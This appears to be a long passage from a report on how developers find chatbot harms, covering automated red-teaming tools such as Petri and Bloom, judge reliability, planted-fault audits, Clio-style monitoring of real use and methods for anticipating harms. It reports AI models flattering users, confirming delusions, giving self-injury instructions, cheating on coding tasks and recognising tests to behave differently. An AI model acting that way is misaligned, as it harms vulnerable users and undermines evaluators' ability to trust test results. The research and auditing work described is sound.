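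The left side is the probability that a particular prompt came before the behaviour, given that the behaviour occurred. It depends on how likely people are to write the prompt and how often the prompt produces the behaviour. Suppose one prompt in a million is a certain question about sleep, and the question gets a harmful reply 1 per cent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻⁸. A string of gibberish might get a harmful reply every time, but if only one prompt in 10¹⁵ is that string, the product is 10⁻¹⁵. The question about sleep is ten million times as likely to have preceded a harmful reply, so a search based on this formula favours it.

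Nobody could calculate how likely the chosen behaviour is for every possible prompt. The investigator therefore first learns to guess a prompt from a reply. It then tries prompts on the target and is rewarded for those that make the behaviour more likely.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) presents another search tool, SURF, which needs only a written description of the failure, such as a chatbot contradicting a user for no good reason. SURF treats each prompt as a combination of attributes, such as the subject, the user's mood and the format of the question. It tries many combinations, sees which produce the failure, and draws similar combinations more often in the next round. If prompts from tired users asking about maths produce the failure unusually often, the next round contains more prompts from tired users and more prompts about maths.

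WeirdChat, the largest published result of Transluce's searches, contains over 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts. In one case, a user asked for a serious ritual to seal a promise with a friend, and the model gave instructions for self-injury. An analyst could put self-harm at the top of the list of losses and still never think of friendship rituals. A program that can find even some such contexts is an advance.

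However, each behaviour in WeirdChat is a reply to a single prompt. The same search would miss a chatbot that gives reasonable advice on the first day but dangerous advice after two months of coaching.

### Seeds and criteria as a list

Petri's seeds are a list of situations that somebody thought worth testing. Anthropic said when it released the tool that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations on a person's idea. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and advised people writing new seeds to brainstorm widely, study real incidents and talk to colleagues, which is much the same advice a team starting a hazard analysis would get.

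The judge's criteria are also a list. Petri's defaults cover what people who study misaligned AI worry about, such as deception, flattery and self-preservation. A developer more worried about medical advice would need to add criteria for it. Some defaults, such as "concerning" and "needs attention", are deliberately vague and could catch a harm that nobody named. But the judge can only catch a harm that is visible in the conversation. If no seed gives the simulated student an eating disorder, her diet plan will probably look acceptable.

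Transluce's search begins with named harms as well. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for five broad kinds:

- harm to the user
- inappropriate or illicit behaviour
- false accounts of what the model had done
- harmful or illegal advice
- misinformation

Each kind of harmful behaviour needs a definition precise enough for a judge to apply. *Toward a public science of model behavior* says that testers usually measure one behaviour as a proxy for a wider tendency or risk. With a poor definition, they can measure the wrong thing precisely. Many behaviours also lack standards for what counts as good, according to *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's tools. For example, doctors might disagree about how long a chatbot should coach someone who is losing weight.

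Automated search needs someone to list the losses, which is much easier than writing the list STPA needs. Hazard analysts had the least trouble naming losses. They had the most trouble listing the conditions of use, and automated search takes over part of that work.

### Searches that need less of a list

A search rewarded only for success tends to find the same flaw repeatedly, as some crowdworkers did with their insult template. One remedy is to reward variety. *AlphaPetri*, a forum post, describes a program that writes seeds for Petri and scores them mainly on whether they worked, with a bonus for novelty and a penalty for duplicates. Bloom lets the tester set the variety directly. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 conversations has ten distinct scenarios and four variants of each. A higher setting covers more situations but gives less information about how small changes affect each one.

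Clustering helps people find odd behaviour without saying in advance what would be odd. Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into patterns, so a reader had about 1,300 entries to review instead of 175,000 transcripts. They sampled more replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurred, and had a model rank the entries by how surprising or dangerous they seemed, so a reader with limited time can start with the highest-ranked. The method still depends on the original list, because they clustered only transcripts that met a definition of harm. However, the Russian reply does not fit any of the five kinds very well, which suggests that the method can still find some unexpected behaviour.

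Comparing two versions of a model requires even less foresight. A company could send 10,000 ordinary questions to both the old and new versions, have a third model describe how each pair of replies differs, and group the descriptions. If the third model reports in 600 cases that the new version praises the user's idea more, someone can decide whether that is a problem. The comparison can reveal flattery, which was the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT, even if nobody listed it as a hazard beforehand.

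Anthropic has made more limited comparisons. It has used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*. Petri suits comparison better than absolute measurement, because a model's average score depends heavily on which seeds the testers wrote. If two versions face the same seeds, a difference between their scores is still meaningful. But the comparison covers only those seeds, so it still depends on a list of what to test.

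Even a comparison of the old and new versions on ordinary questions misses harms that both share. If both give crash diets to people with eating disorders, the comparison shows no difference. The method works best for harms that an update introduces, but a new feature such as memory may have no earlier version to compare it with.

### Errors by the judge

Nobody can read every conversation from these searches, so the results depend heavily on the model that judges them. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 models' scores with human scores on 40 conversations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the conversations much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement on the order). The next best had a correlation of 0.75. These results are encouraging, but the 40 conversations covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, and the researchers had refined their instructions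 by studying these two models' mistakes.

The choice of judge can also change the results. In the first Petri trial, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models milder scores than other judges did. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, tended to give scores of either 1 or 10 and underrated worrying conversations. Even when the same judge scored the same conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85.

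Human raters do not agree well either. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate attacks that a crowdworker had already rated, agreement on the five-point scale was poor, with a kappa of 0.32. The reviewers agreed more among themselves on a yes-or-no rating, but kappa was still only 0.55. Some attacks asked for instructions in chemistry or weapons, and the researchers could not tell whether the raters knew enough to judge the answers. Some apparent errors by automated judges are therefore disagreements about what counts as harm.

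Automated search makes the judge's mistakes worse, because a program rewarded for high scores will exploit flaws in the scoring. An early judge for WeirdChat counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the transcripts each search produced, then revised the judge's definition until the judge consistently agreed with the labels. This is slow, but it corrects the errors the search is most likely to find.

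Human review of an automated judge's verdicts mostly catches false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, and a judge that flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the rest. The judge flags 90 harmful conversations and 495 harmless ones. A few people could read all 585 in a week or two and discard the false alarms. The other ten harmful conversations are among the 9,415 that the judge passed. If staff read 200 of those at random, they would find 0.2 harmful ones on average, so they would most likely find none. They would also most likely find none if the judge had missed every case of a harm that its criteria did not describe.

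### Whether people and programs find the same harms

If automated testers found everything that people find, companies could reserve human testers for other work. Little direct evidence exists on whether they do. Ganguli and colleagues reported harms similar to those found in an earlier automated effort, but left a systematic comparison of human and automated testing for later.

To test programs that search for harmful behaviour, researchers have planted faults in models and checked whether the programs find them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a program that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Bloom, another program, had an easier task because it was given the behaviour to look for. It distinguished models with a planted quirk from ordinary ones for 9 of 10 quirks. The exception was self-promotion.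 Gupta and colleagues read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one with the quirk.

Planted faults are useful because the researchers know what the test should find. But researchers can plant only behaviour they have already thought of and can describe, so a program that finds 70 per cent of planted faults may find a much smaller share of the harms nobody has imagined. The results also do not show whether human testers would have missed the same three.

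The choice of tester matters, whether it is a person or a program. Experts who tested OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 raised copyright and trademark issues, which Ganguli and colleagues' project did not cover. In Bloom, GPT-5 as the tester hardly brought out one planted quirk, a growing cheerfulness, that other models brought out easily. A company that can afford one automated auditor can usually afford several. Using several is probably the cheapest way to widen the search, but it would still be unwise to drop the human testers.

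### Chatbots that recognise a test

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that many capable models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, which could make them look safer than they are. Some of the clues were crude. In one early Petri scenario, messages were dated 2024, before some models' training data ended. The simulated users also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats, and asked nearly six times as many questions per message.

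For the second version of Petri, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3 per cent. The developers relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and have no firm evidence on how much the changes reduce unstated awareness.

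Borrowing parts of the real product also makes tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from deployed systems. The average score on a measure of how hard it is to tell an audit from real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The target's rate of cheating on its coding tasks did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests may not have been misleading about that behaviour. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that realism roughly tripled when researchers combined a real coding set-up with repeated criticism of the auditor's drafts.

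More natural wording seems to do little to make tests realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* finds that the bigger problem is the plot. A story in which an employee happens upon a damning memo on an ordinary afternoon is unlikely, however well the auditor writes it. But a story can also be too subtle. When Anthropic placed temptations later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material, some models missed them, so the test no longer measured how those models would respond.

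A chatbot may give the student the same diet plan whether or not it recognises a test. In that case, the larger difficulty is that the auditor may not behave like the student. Real users leave things out, come back after a bad weekend and act on what they read. A simulated conversation of 30 turns can include only as much of this as the seed's author and the auditor think to put in. *Chunky Post-Training*, whose tool is meant to find failures before release, says developers typically discover the full range of failures only after release, as conversations with many different users accumulate.

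## The case for learning about harms from real use

Developers have to imagine a chatbot's users before release, but can observe real ones afterwards. Someone with an eating disorder will ask for a fast weight-loss plan whether or not an analyst has listed eating disorders or a tester has covered them in testing. People who favour learning from real use want developers to find such conversations, work out which lead to harm, and correct the chatbot quickly.

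The best argument for learning from real use is the amount of evidence it produces. Gupta and colleagues' tests with Bloom used 19,200 simulated conversations. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users started only one conversation a week, they would produce that many in about ten seconds. Real users are also far more varied than any team of testers, and they act on the replies.

Medicines regulators require trials before they approve a drug, but they also collect reports of suspected side effects afterwards, because a trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 50,000. Similarly, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) presents monitoring real use as a complement to red teaming.

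### How Clio sorts conversations

Users send Anthropic's Claude millions of messages a day. No team could read them all, and many contain things that the users would not want a stranger to read. Tamkin and colleagues therefore built Clio, a tool in which language models do the reading and analysts see only descriptions of groups of similar conversations. It works as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a set question, such as what the user wants the assistant to do. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. A message from Ana in Leeds, who wants to lose ten kilos before her sister's wedding, might become "the user wants a plan for rapid weight loss".
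2. Software converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A request to "get thin fast" lands near Ana's although the two share almost no words.
3. A standard algorithm called *k*-means sorts the summaries into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* points, assigns each summary to the nearest point, moves each point to the average position of its summaries, and repeats this until the clusters settle.
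4. The software drops any cluster that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Another check removes any description that still contains them.
6. The software arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings. Analysts browse them and look more closely at anything worrying.

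To check how well Clio sorts conversations, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 of them on known topics in several languages. Clio put 94 per cent in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. But the test covered only topics, and it is much harder to recognise that a diet plan has harmed someone. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which a large company can easily afford.

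The privacy rules make rare harms difficult to find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which is about extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum cluster size. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a particular harm, a sample of a million would have about ten. With a minimum of 50, those ten would either be dropped or end up in a larger cluster about something else. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum and lets a small number of staff trace conversations back to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a harm is absent.

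Clio has found patterns that nobody could have seen in any one conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was innocent, but the accounts belonged to a network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's safety filters, which often let through translations of sexually explicit text but flagged requests for help with a CV or with the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures.

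Most of these discoveries concern people who were breaking the company's rules, often by sending nearly identical requests from many accounts. A person whom the chatbot is harming has no reason to produce a pattern that is so easy to detect.

### Looking for harm to the user

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for harm of that kind in 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. They studied *disempowerment*, meaning that a user comes to believe false things, makes moral judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. A model rated how far each conversation could lead to this. It rated 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on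 relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

The clusters supplied details that would be hard to invent. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them, and users apparently sent them as written. But because Sharma and colleagues began with a list of three kinds of disempowerment, they could easily miss other harms, such as a diet plan that was accurate and welcome but dangerous to the person who asked for it.

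They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that relied on low ratings to find harm could therefore miss many of these conversations.

Clusters can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however trivial, and recommends giving it an option such as "nothing notable". The descriptions also tend towards the worst interpretation, partly because the instructions favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

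### Access for outsiders

A safety record is hard to trust if only the provider can examine it. In 2026 Anthropic, which by then had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", ran a pilot that partly addresses this problem. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions and received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations. The groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic.

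The company still decided what data to share. It redacted or removed clusters that covered between 3 and 4.3 per cent of conversations in each study, mainly because they described ways around its safeguards. It also withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions, because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. The researchers could not check this because they never saw the conversations. They studied collaboration with AI, users' feelings and programmers' productivity, so the pilot did not test whether outsiders could use the tool to search for harm.

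Privacy is the usual reason for denying outsiders access, but it may be a weaker reason than it used to be. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. *Urania* (2025) presents a similar tool that formally guarantees differential privacy, which roughly means that the published results would be almost equally likely if any one person's data were missing. This guarantee necessarily hides very small groups too.

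Researchers can also study harms without the provider's permission. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically shared their chat logs, and researchers read all the usable ones, which came from 19 people. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds categories of harm from social media posts about AI. Researchers can't use either source to estimate how common a harm is, because the people who come forward are unlikely to be typical, but they can learn what the harm looks like.

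### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

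(For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages includes implicit ones and suicidal thoughts without a plan.)

Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million. At 800 million, 0.07 per cent is 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million. Adding the rows together would count some people twice, because they show more than one sign.

OpenAI cautions that when something is this rare, a small difference in method can change the estimate considerably. Suppose that 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. Counting the flags would give a rate of 0.16 per cent, more than twice the true figure. If the detector wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, the same count would give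 0.07 per cent, which is almost correct.

The figures also describe the users' state, not harm that ChatGPT did to them. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and talking to ChatGPT may have helped some of them. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who do not use a chatbot.

OpenAI acted on what it found by updating GPT-5. It estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65 to 80 per cent in real use. It also added emotional reliance, and psychiatric emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the new tests concentrate on cases that existing models handled badly. On the mental-health test, the previous version of GPT-5 gave the desired reply 27 per cent of the time and the updated version 92 per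 cent. The high score is unsurprising, because OpenAI had trained the updated version towards the same definition of a good reply. Even the clinicians who helped agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of replies.

### Harms that develop slowly

Ordinary monitoring is poor at detecting changes that take months. Clio-style studies usually treat each conversation separately, and people may not tell a chatbot that they have stopped seeing their friends. Researchers can learn more by following the same people over time.

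*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Each participant used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and had one of three kinds of conversation: personal (for example, about what they were most grateful for), non-personal (for example, about how historical events shaped technology) or on any topic they liked. This made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

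By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. At equal levels of use, people in the voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The differences were small, with coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4.

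In a study by Fang and colleagues, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers assigned people to a type of chatbot and conversation but let them decide how long to talk beyond the minimum, so heavy use may not have caused the loneliness. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

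The study provides little evidence about harms that take longer than a month to develop. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could not detect any earlier change. The sample was also too small to study rare harms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 per cent, fewer than one of the 981 participants would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

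Later studies disagree on the direction of the effect, perhaps because they tested different products in different ways. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people spend at least ten minutes a day with either a companion chatbot or word games for three weeks. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the groups. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, but the difference was gone by the third. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to improve students' well-being, over a semester. Loneliness fell among students with and without the app, but faster among those who had it.

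*Living with AI Companions* (2026) measured the same people at two points in time and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. People who used a chatbot more intensively at first were also more likely to treat it as a companion later, but early companionship did not predict more intensive use later. This suggests that someone might start with homework or recipes and only later treat the chatbot as a friend. A randomised study would give stronger evidence of cause.

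Relatives sometimes see harm that doesn't appear in chat logs. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, and its questionnaire for relatives and others close to a user covers how the person's behaviour changed and whether they withdrew from real-world relationships. The company may be unable to tell a user who recovers from one who goes into hospital, because both stop writing. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues regard their count of users whom Claude actually disempowered as a likely lower bound, because people who regret following its advice may never come back to say so.

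### Incident databases and the duty to report

The AI Incident Database collects news articles that people submit and editors review, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news articles automatically. A case therefore normally has to interest a journalist before either can include it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, say that the databases contain only a fraction of the harm AI does. They over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harms. For example, a database may well include a teenager's suicide but will almost certainly miss someone's relapse into an eating disorder.

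Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether chatbots in the United States were becoming more likely to encourage self-harm, or to fail to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's monitor had 77 for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of user numbers, they calculated that the real number of such conversations was 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

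The estimated number of conversations that gave chatbots the opportunity to respond badly rose from 4 million to 12 million, while the share of these with a bad response fell from 60 to about 33 per cent. Chatbots could therefore be getting safer per conversation even as total harm grew, but a count of incidents would show only the growth.

The totals are probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, and OpenAI says that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent ordinary use. The downward trend is more believable, but the researchers' own calculation puts its probability at only about 59 per cent.

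Mandatory reporting could bring in cases that never reach the news. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (as quoted by Mishcon de Reya). The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to have staff and procedures for incident reporting throughout a model's life (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

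The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) covers only a separate duty that applies to high-risk systems. Mengesha and colleagues object that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious, and that nobody has to publish the reports. One company could therefore report a harm without its competitors learning to look for it. A provider also has to hear about an incident before it can report it.

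### Signal detection

Drug-safety analysts have long worked with reports that are incomplete and biased. They seldom know how many patients suffered a side effect without reporting it, so they compare the reports on one drug with those on others. If a side effect makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports, they treat this as a *signal*, a reason to investigate.

A chatbot company could do the same with complaints about a new version. Suppose it has these:

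| | Reports that mention the harm | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 970 |
| Other versions | 50 | 9,950 |

The *reporting odds ratio* divides the odds that a report on the new version mentions the harm by the same odds for the other versions:

(30 ÷ 970) ÷ (50 ÷ 9,950) ≈ 6.2.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.9 to 9.7. A common rule in drug safety is to call a result a signal if there are at least three reports and the lower limit is above 1, so this result easily meets the rule.

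This still doesn't show that the new version is six times as dangerous. The table counts reports rather than users, and a newspaper article about the new version could have prompted most of the 30. People who choose a new version may also differ from those who stay with an old one. The ratio also depends on unrelated complaints. If 500 of the other 970 reports on the new version concerned a login fault, and the company had fixed it before anyone complained, the ratio would have been 12.7, even though the chatbot had harmed the same number of people.

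A low ratio does not prove safety either. If all versions share a harm, the ratio will be close to 1, and a test that compares versions would miss the harm too. The ratio can also reveal a harm only if someone has sorted the complaints into categories that show it. Drug safety has a standard dictionary of medical terms for this purpose, but a complaint that a chatbot "made my daughter worse" could fit almost any category. Clustering the complaints first, as Clio does with conversations, might help.

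### Harm before anyone learns from it

With all these methods, the developer learns nothing until somebody is harmed or nearly harmed. Supporters can reply that a staged release limits how many people are harmed. If OpenAI first gave a new version of ChatGPT to 1 per cent of users, a fault that harmed one user in a million each week would harm 12 people a week instead of 1,200.

A smaller release also produces less evidence. If one in ten people harmed sends a report, the company will receive about one report a week, and it may take months to notice a pattern. Slow harms take a long trial to detect, however many users take part. A company has to wait at least two months to learn what happens when a chatbot with memory coaches someone for two months, and few companies will hold back a product that long while competitors release theirs.

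Learning about harms from real use also raises a question of consent. Patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part and have a doctor watching over them, while people who happen to receive a new version of a chatbot have usually only accepted its terms of service.

Learning about harms from real use is easiest to defend for mild or reversible harms, where the company can notice early cases and fix the fault before many more people suffer. It is much harder to defend for suicide, and it is unacceptable for something like help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because even one case would be too many.

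## Can harms be listed before release?

To prevent even the first suicide, a developer has to think of the harm before release. The first disagreement among the four views is over whether developers can do this. Hong and colleagues hold that companies could often have anticipated the unintended harms they caused. People who favour learning from real use think that many harms are discovered only when somebody suffers them.

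Suppose a company releases a chatbot that gives crash diets to people with eating disorders. It could have missed this harm in three ways. In a *failure of imagination*, nobody at the company thought of eating disorders. In a *failure of priority*, someone listed the harm, but it was number 700 of 1,159 and the team never got that far. In a *failure of measurement*, everyone agreed that the harm mattered, but no test covered it, so the chatbot passed. These failures have different remedies. Inviting more people to a brainstorming session may prevent a failure of imagination, but it also makes the list longer and harder to prioritize.

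Most research on this question has focused on imagining possible harms. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* argues that researchers had concentrated on two kinds of harm, the unfair allocation of things like jobs and loans and the demeaning representation of groups, and had overlooked a much wider range.

### Tools that suggest harms to developers

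*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool meant to help people imagine harms systematically. The user describes an AI system and how an organisation will use it. A language model then lists the groups of people the system could affect. These groups form the rows of a table, and the columns are ways the system could go wrong. For each cell, the tool writes the start of a story, such as one in which the reader is a job applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified. Crowdworkers and a language model finish the story by describing the harm. Ten groups of people and four kinds of error would produce 40 stories.

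Buçinca and colleagues tried listing harms in advance for five hypothetical systems, used for hiring, lending, content moderation, monitoring staff messages and diagnosing disease. They collected 4,113 harms from 98 crowdworkers and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The crowdworkers and the model contributed about the same number of distinct harms, but of different types, so the combined list was more varied than either alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI then reviewed the results and found harms they believed they would have missed. Some wanted to see the suggestions first, while others preferred to think for themselves and use the suggestions as a check. They also warned that the method replaces the problem of thinking of harms with the demanding job of reviewing them, much as happened with the trail assistant.

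All five systems gave yes-or-no answers, so it was easy to say what an error would be. A chatbot's errors don't fall into such obvious categories. In pilot tests, Buçinca and colleagues also noticed that when a story left out how the system's output would be used, both people and GPT-3 described bad uses of the system instead of the consequences for the person in the story. They fixed this by stating the use, but someone applying the method to a general-purpose chatbot could state only one use at a time.

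In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) describe a tool they built for people who make AI applications by writing prompts, or instructions, for a language model. They first interviewed ten such developers at Google. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing a prompt, and none of the other six did. Listing harms requires trying to imagine them, and seven of these ten developers did not usually do so while writing prompts.

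Farsight works inside the program where the developer writes the prompt. It shows news articles about similar incidents and a language model's editable suggestions of uses, people affected and harms. In the main test, 42 people spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. They then practised on another product with either Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide, before listing harms from an article summariser without help. People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms than the first time, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more. The written guide, which combined a Microsoft worksheet with a list of 20 categories of harm, made almost no difference (a fall of 0.14). Some participants said they had also begun to think more about the people using the product, including one who had at first thought mainly about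 protecting the AI company.

Seven raters with experience in responsible AI scored all the harms, three raters to each, and found the later ones neither more likely nor more severe on average. But the raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so they could easily have missed a real difference. Wang and colleagues would have preferred to use experts in each field, or people whom the products might affect. The disagreement suggests that failures of priority will be hard to avoid. If specialists can't agree on which harms from a summariser or a maths tutor are serious, a product team will struggle to decide which to deal with first.

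Several newer projects try to make harms vivid or specific. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) ("RAI" is responsible AI) uses memorable stories to engage developers who see no reason to assess harms. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) presents a tool that suggests one risk at a time, in under ten words. Its instructions to the model give "Creates bias in the system" as a bad example and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good one. Asking for specific risks is sensible because a tester can act on the good example immediately.

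The same tool has to label every risk with one of six categories based on a list that DeepMind researchers drew up in 2021. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of published risks, also started from those six categories, partly because other researchers cited them often. Farsight and BLIP both draw on past incidents. According to *RiskLens* (2026), BLIP collects the undesirable consequences of technologies from online articles. These tools and categories help developers avoid repeating known mistakes, but they are less likely to identify harms that nobody has written about. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the related worry that a language model's suggestions reflect the biases of its training data.

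### Asking the public

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) argue that anticipating harms has relied too heavily on experts. They cite studies that found experts' foresight prone to bias, and argue that who people are shapes the questions they ask and therefore the harms they find. Ordinary people can see side effects in daily life that specialists overlook. Ordinary people should also start without a ready-made list of harms, which would steer them towards what experts already expect. The paper also makes a democratic argument that deciding which future is desirable is a matter of values, so the people who will live in that future should have a say.

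In August and September 2023, Kieslich and colleagues had 156 residents of EU countries each write a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, in which generative AI harms the news. A third took part as news consumers, a third as "content creators" such as journalists and copywriters, and a third as technology developers. The researchers discarded 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that participants had probably rushed or written with a chatbot, which left 119.

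All three groups wrote about job losses, factual errors and the difficulty of telling truth from fiction. News consumers and content creators also wrote about addiction, and only news consumers raised mental harm. Technology developers mentioned neither. Supporters of wider participation would predict this kind of difference, and addiction and mental harm later caused the most trouble for chatbot companies. But the comparison is based on 35 consumers and 43 developers writing about the news, and one or two writers could account for the difference. Most participants were also white and well educated, a limitation Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge.

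In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 participants in the United States wrote stories about the good and bad effects personal chatbots might have, and explained how each effect related to their own values. The study used stories partly because these chatbots have no clearly defined purpose, which is also an obstacle for hazard analysts. The effects participants anticipated varied with their background and their attitude to AI.

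In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked the public to supply both the uses and the harms. They recruited 295 US participants, aiming for a range of ages and ethnicities, and described to them an invented technology, "Tech-X", which can follow any instruction to produce text, images or code. They also described a much more capable version five to ten years in the future. Each participant listed tasks for the technology and chose the one they thought it would change most. They then described what could go wrong if the technology failed at that task, if someone misused it, and if nobody was allowed to use it for that task.

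Few methods of hazard analysis address the effects of *not* developing a use as directly as the study's last question. A chatbot that refuses to discuss medicines, for example, may leave some people worse off. In the study, the expected effects of not developing a use were more closely related to participants' final verdicts than the effects of developing it. Participants also raised concerns that Mun and colleagues regard as complementary to experts' lists of harms, including distrust of institutions and the need for regulation to protect mental health. Participants took a median of 25 minutes, which is little time for these questions but probably more than most users ever spend thinking about what a chatbot could do to them.

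These three studies of the public and the two of developers' tools assessed harms by their number, variety, relevance or apparent seriousness. The harms could not be checked against events before publication, because the systems were hypothetical or the harms lay years ahead. Kieslich and colleagues ask for plausible futures rather than predictions, so they would not regard such a check as the point. But their stories are set in 2028, and Mun and colleagues have published every participant's answers, so someone could still compare both with what happens.

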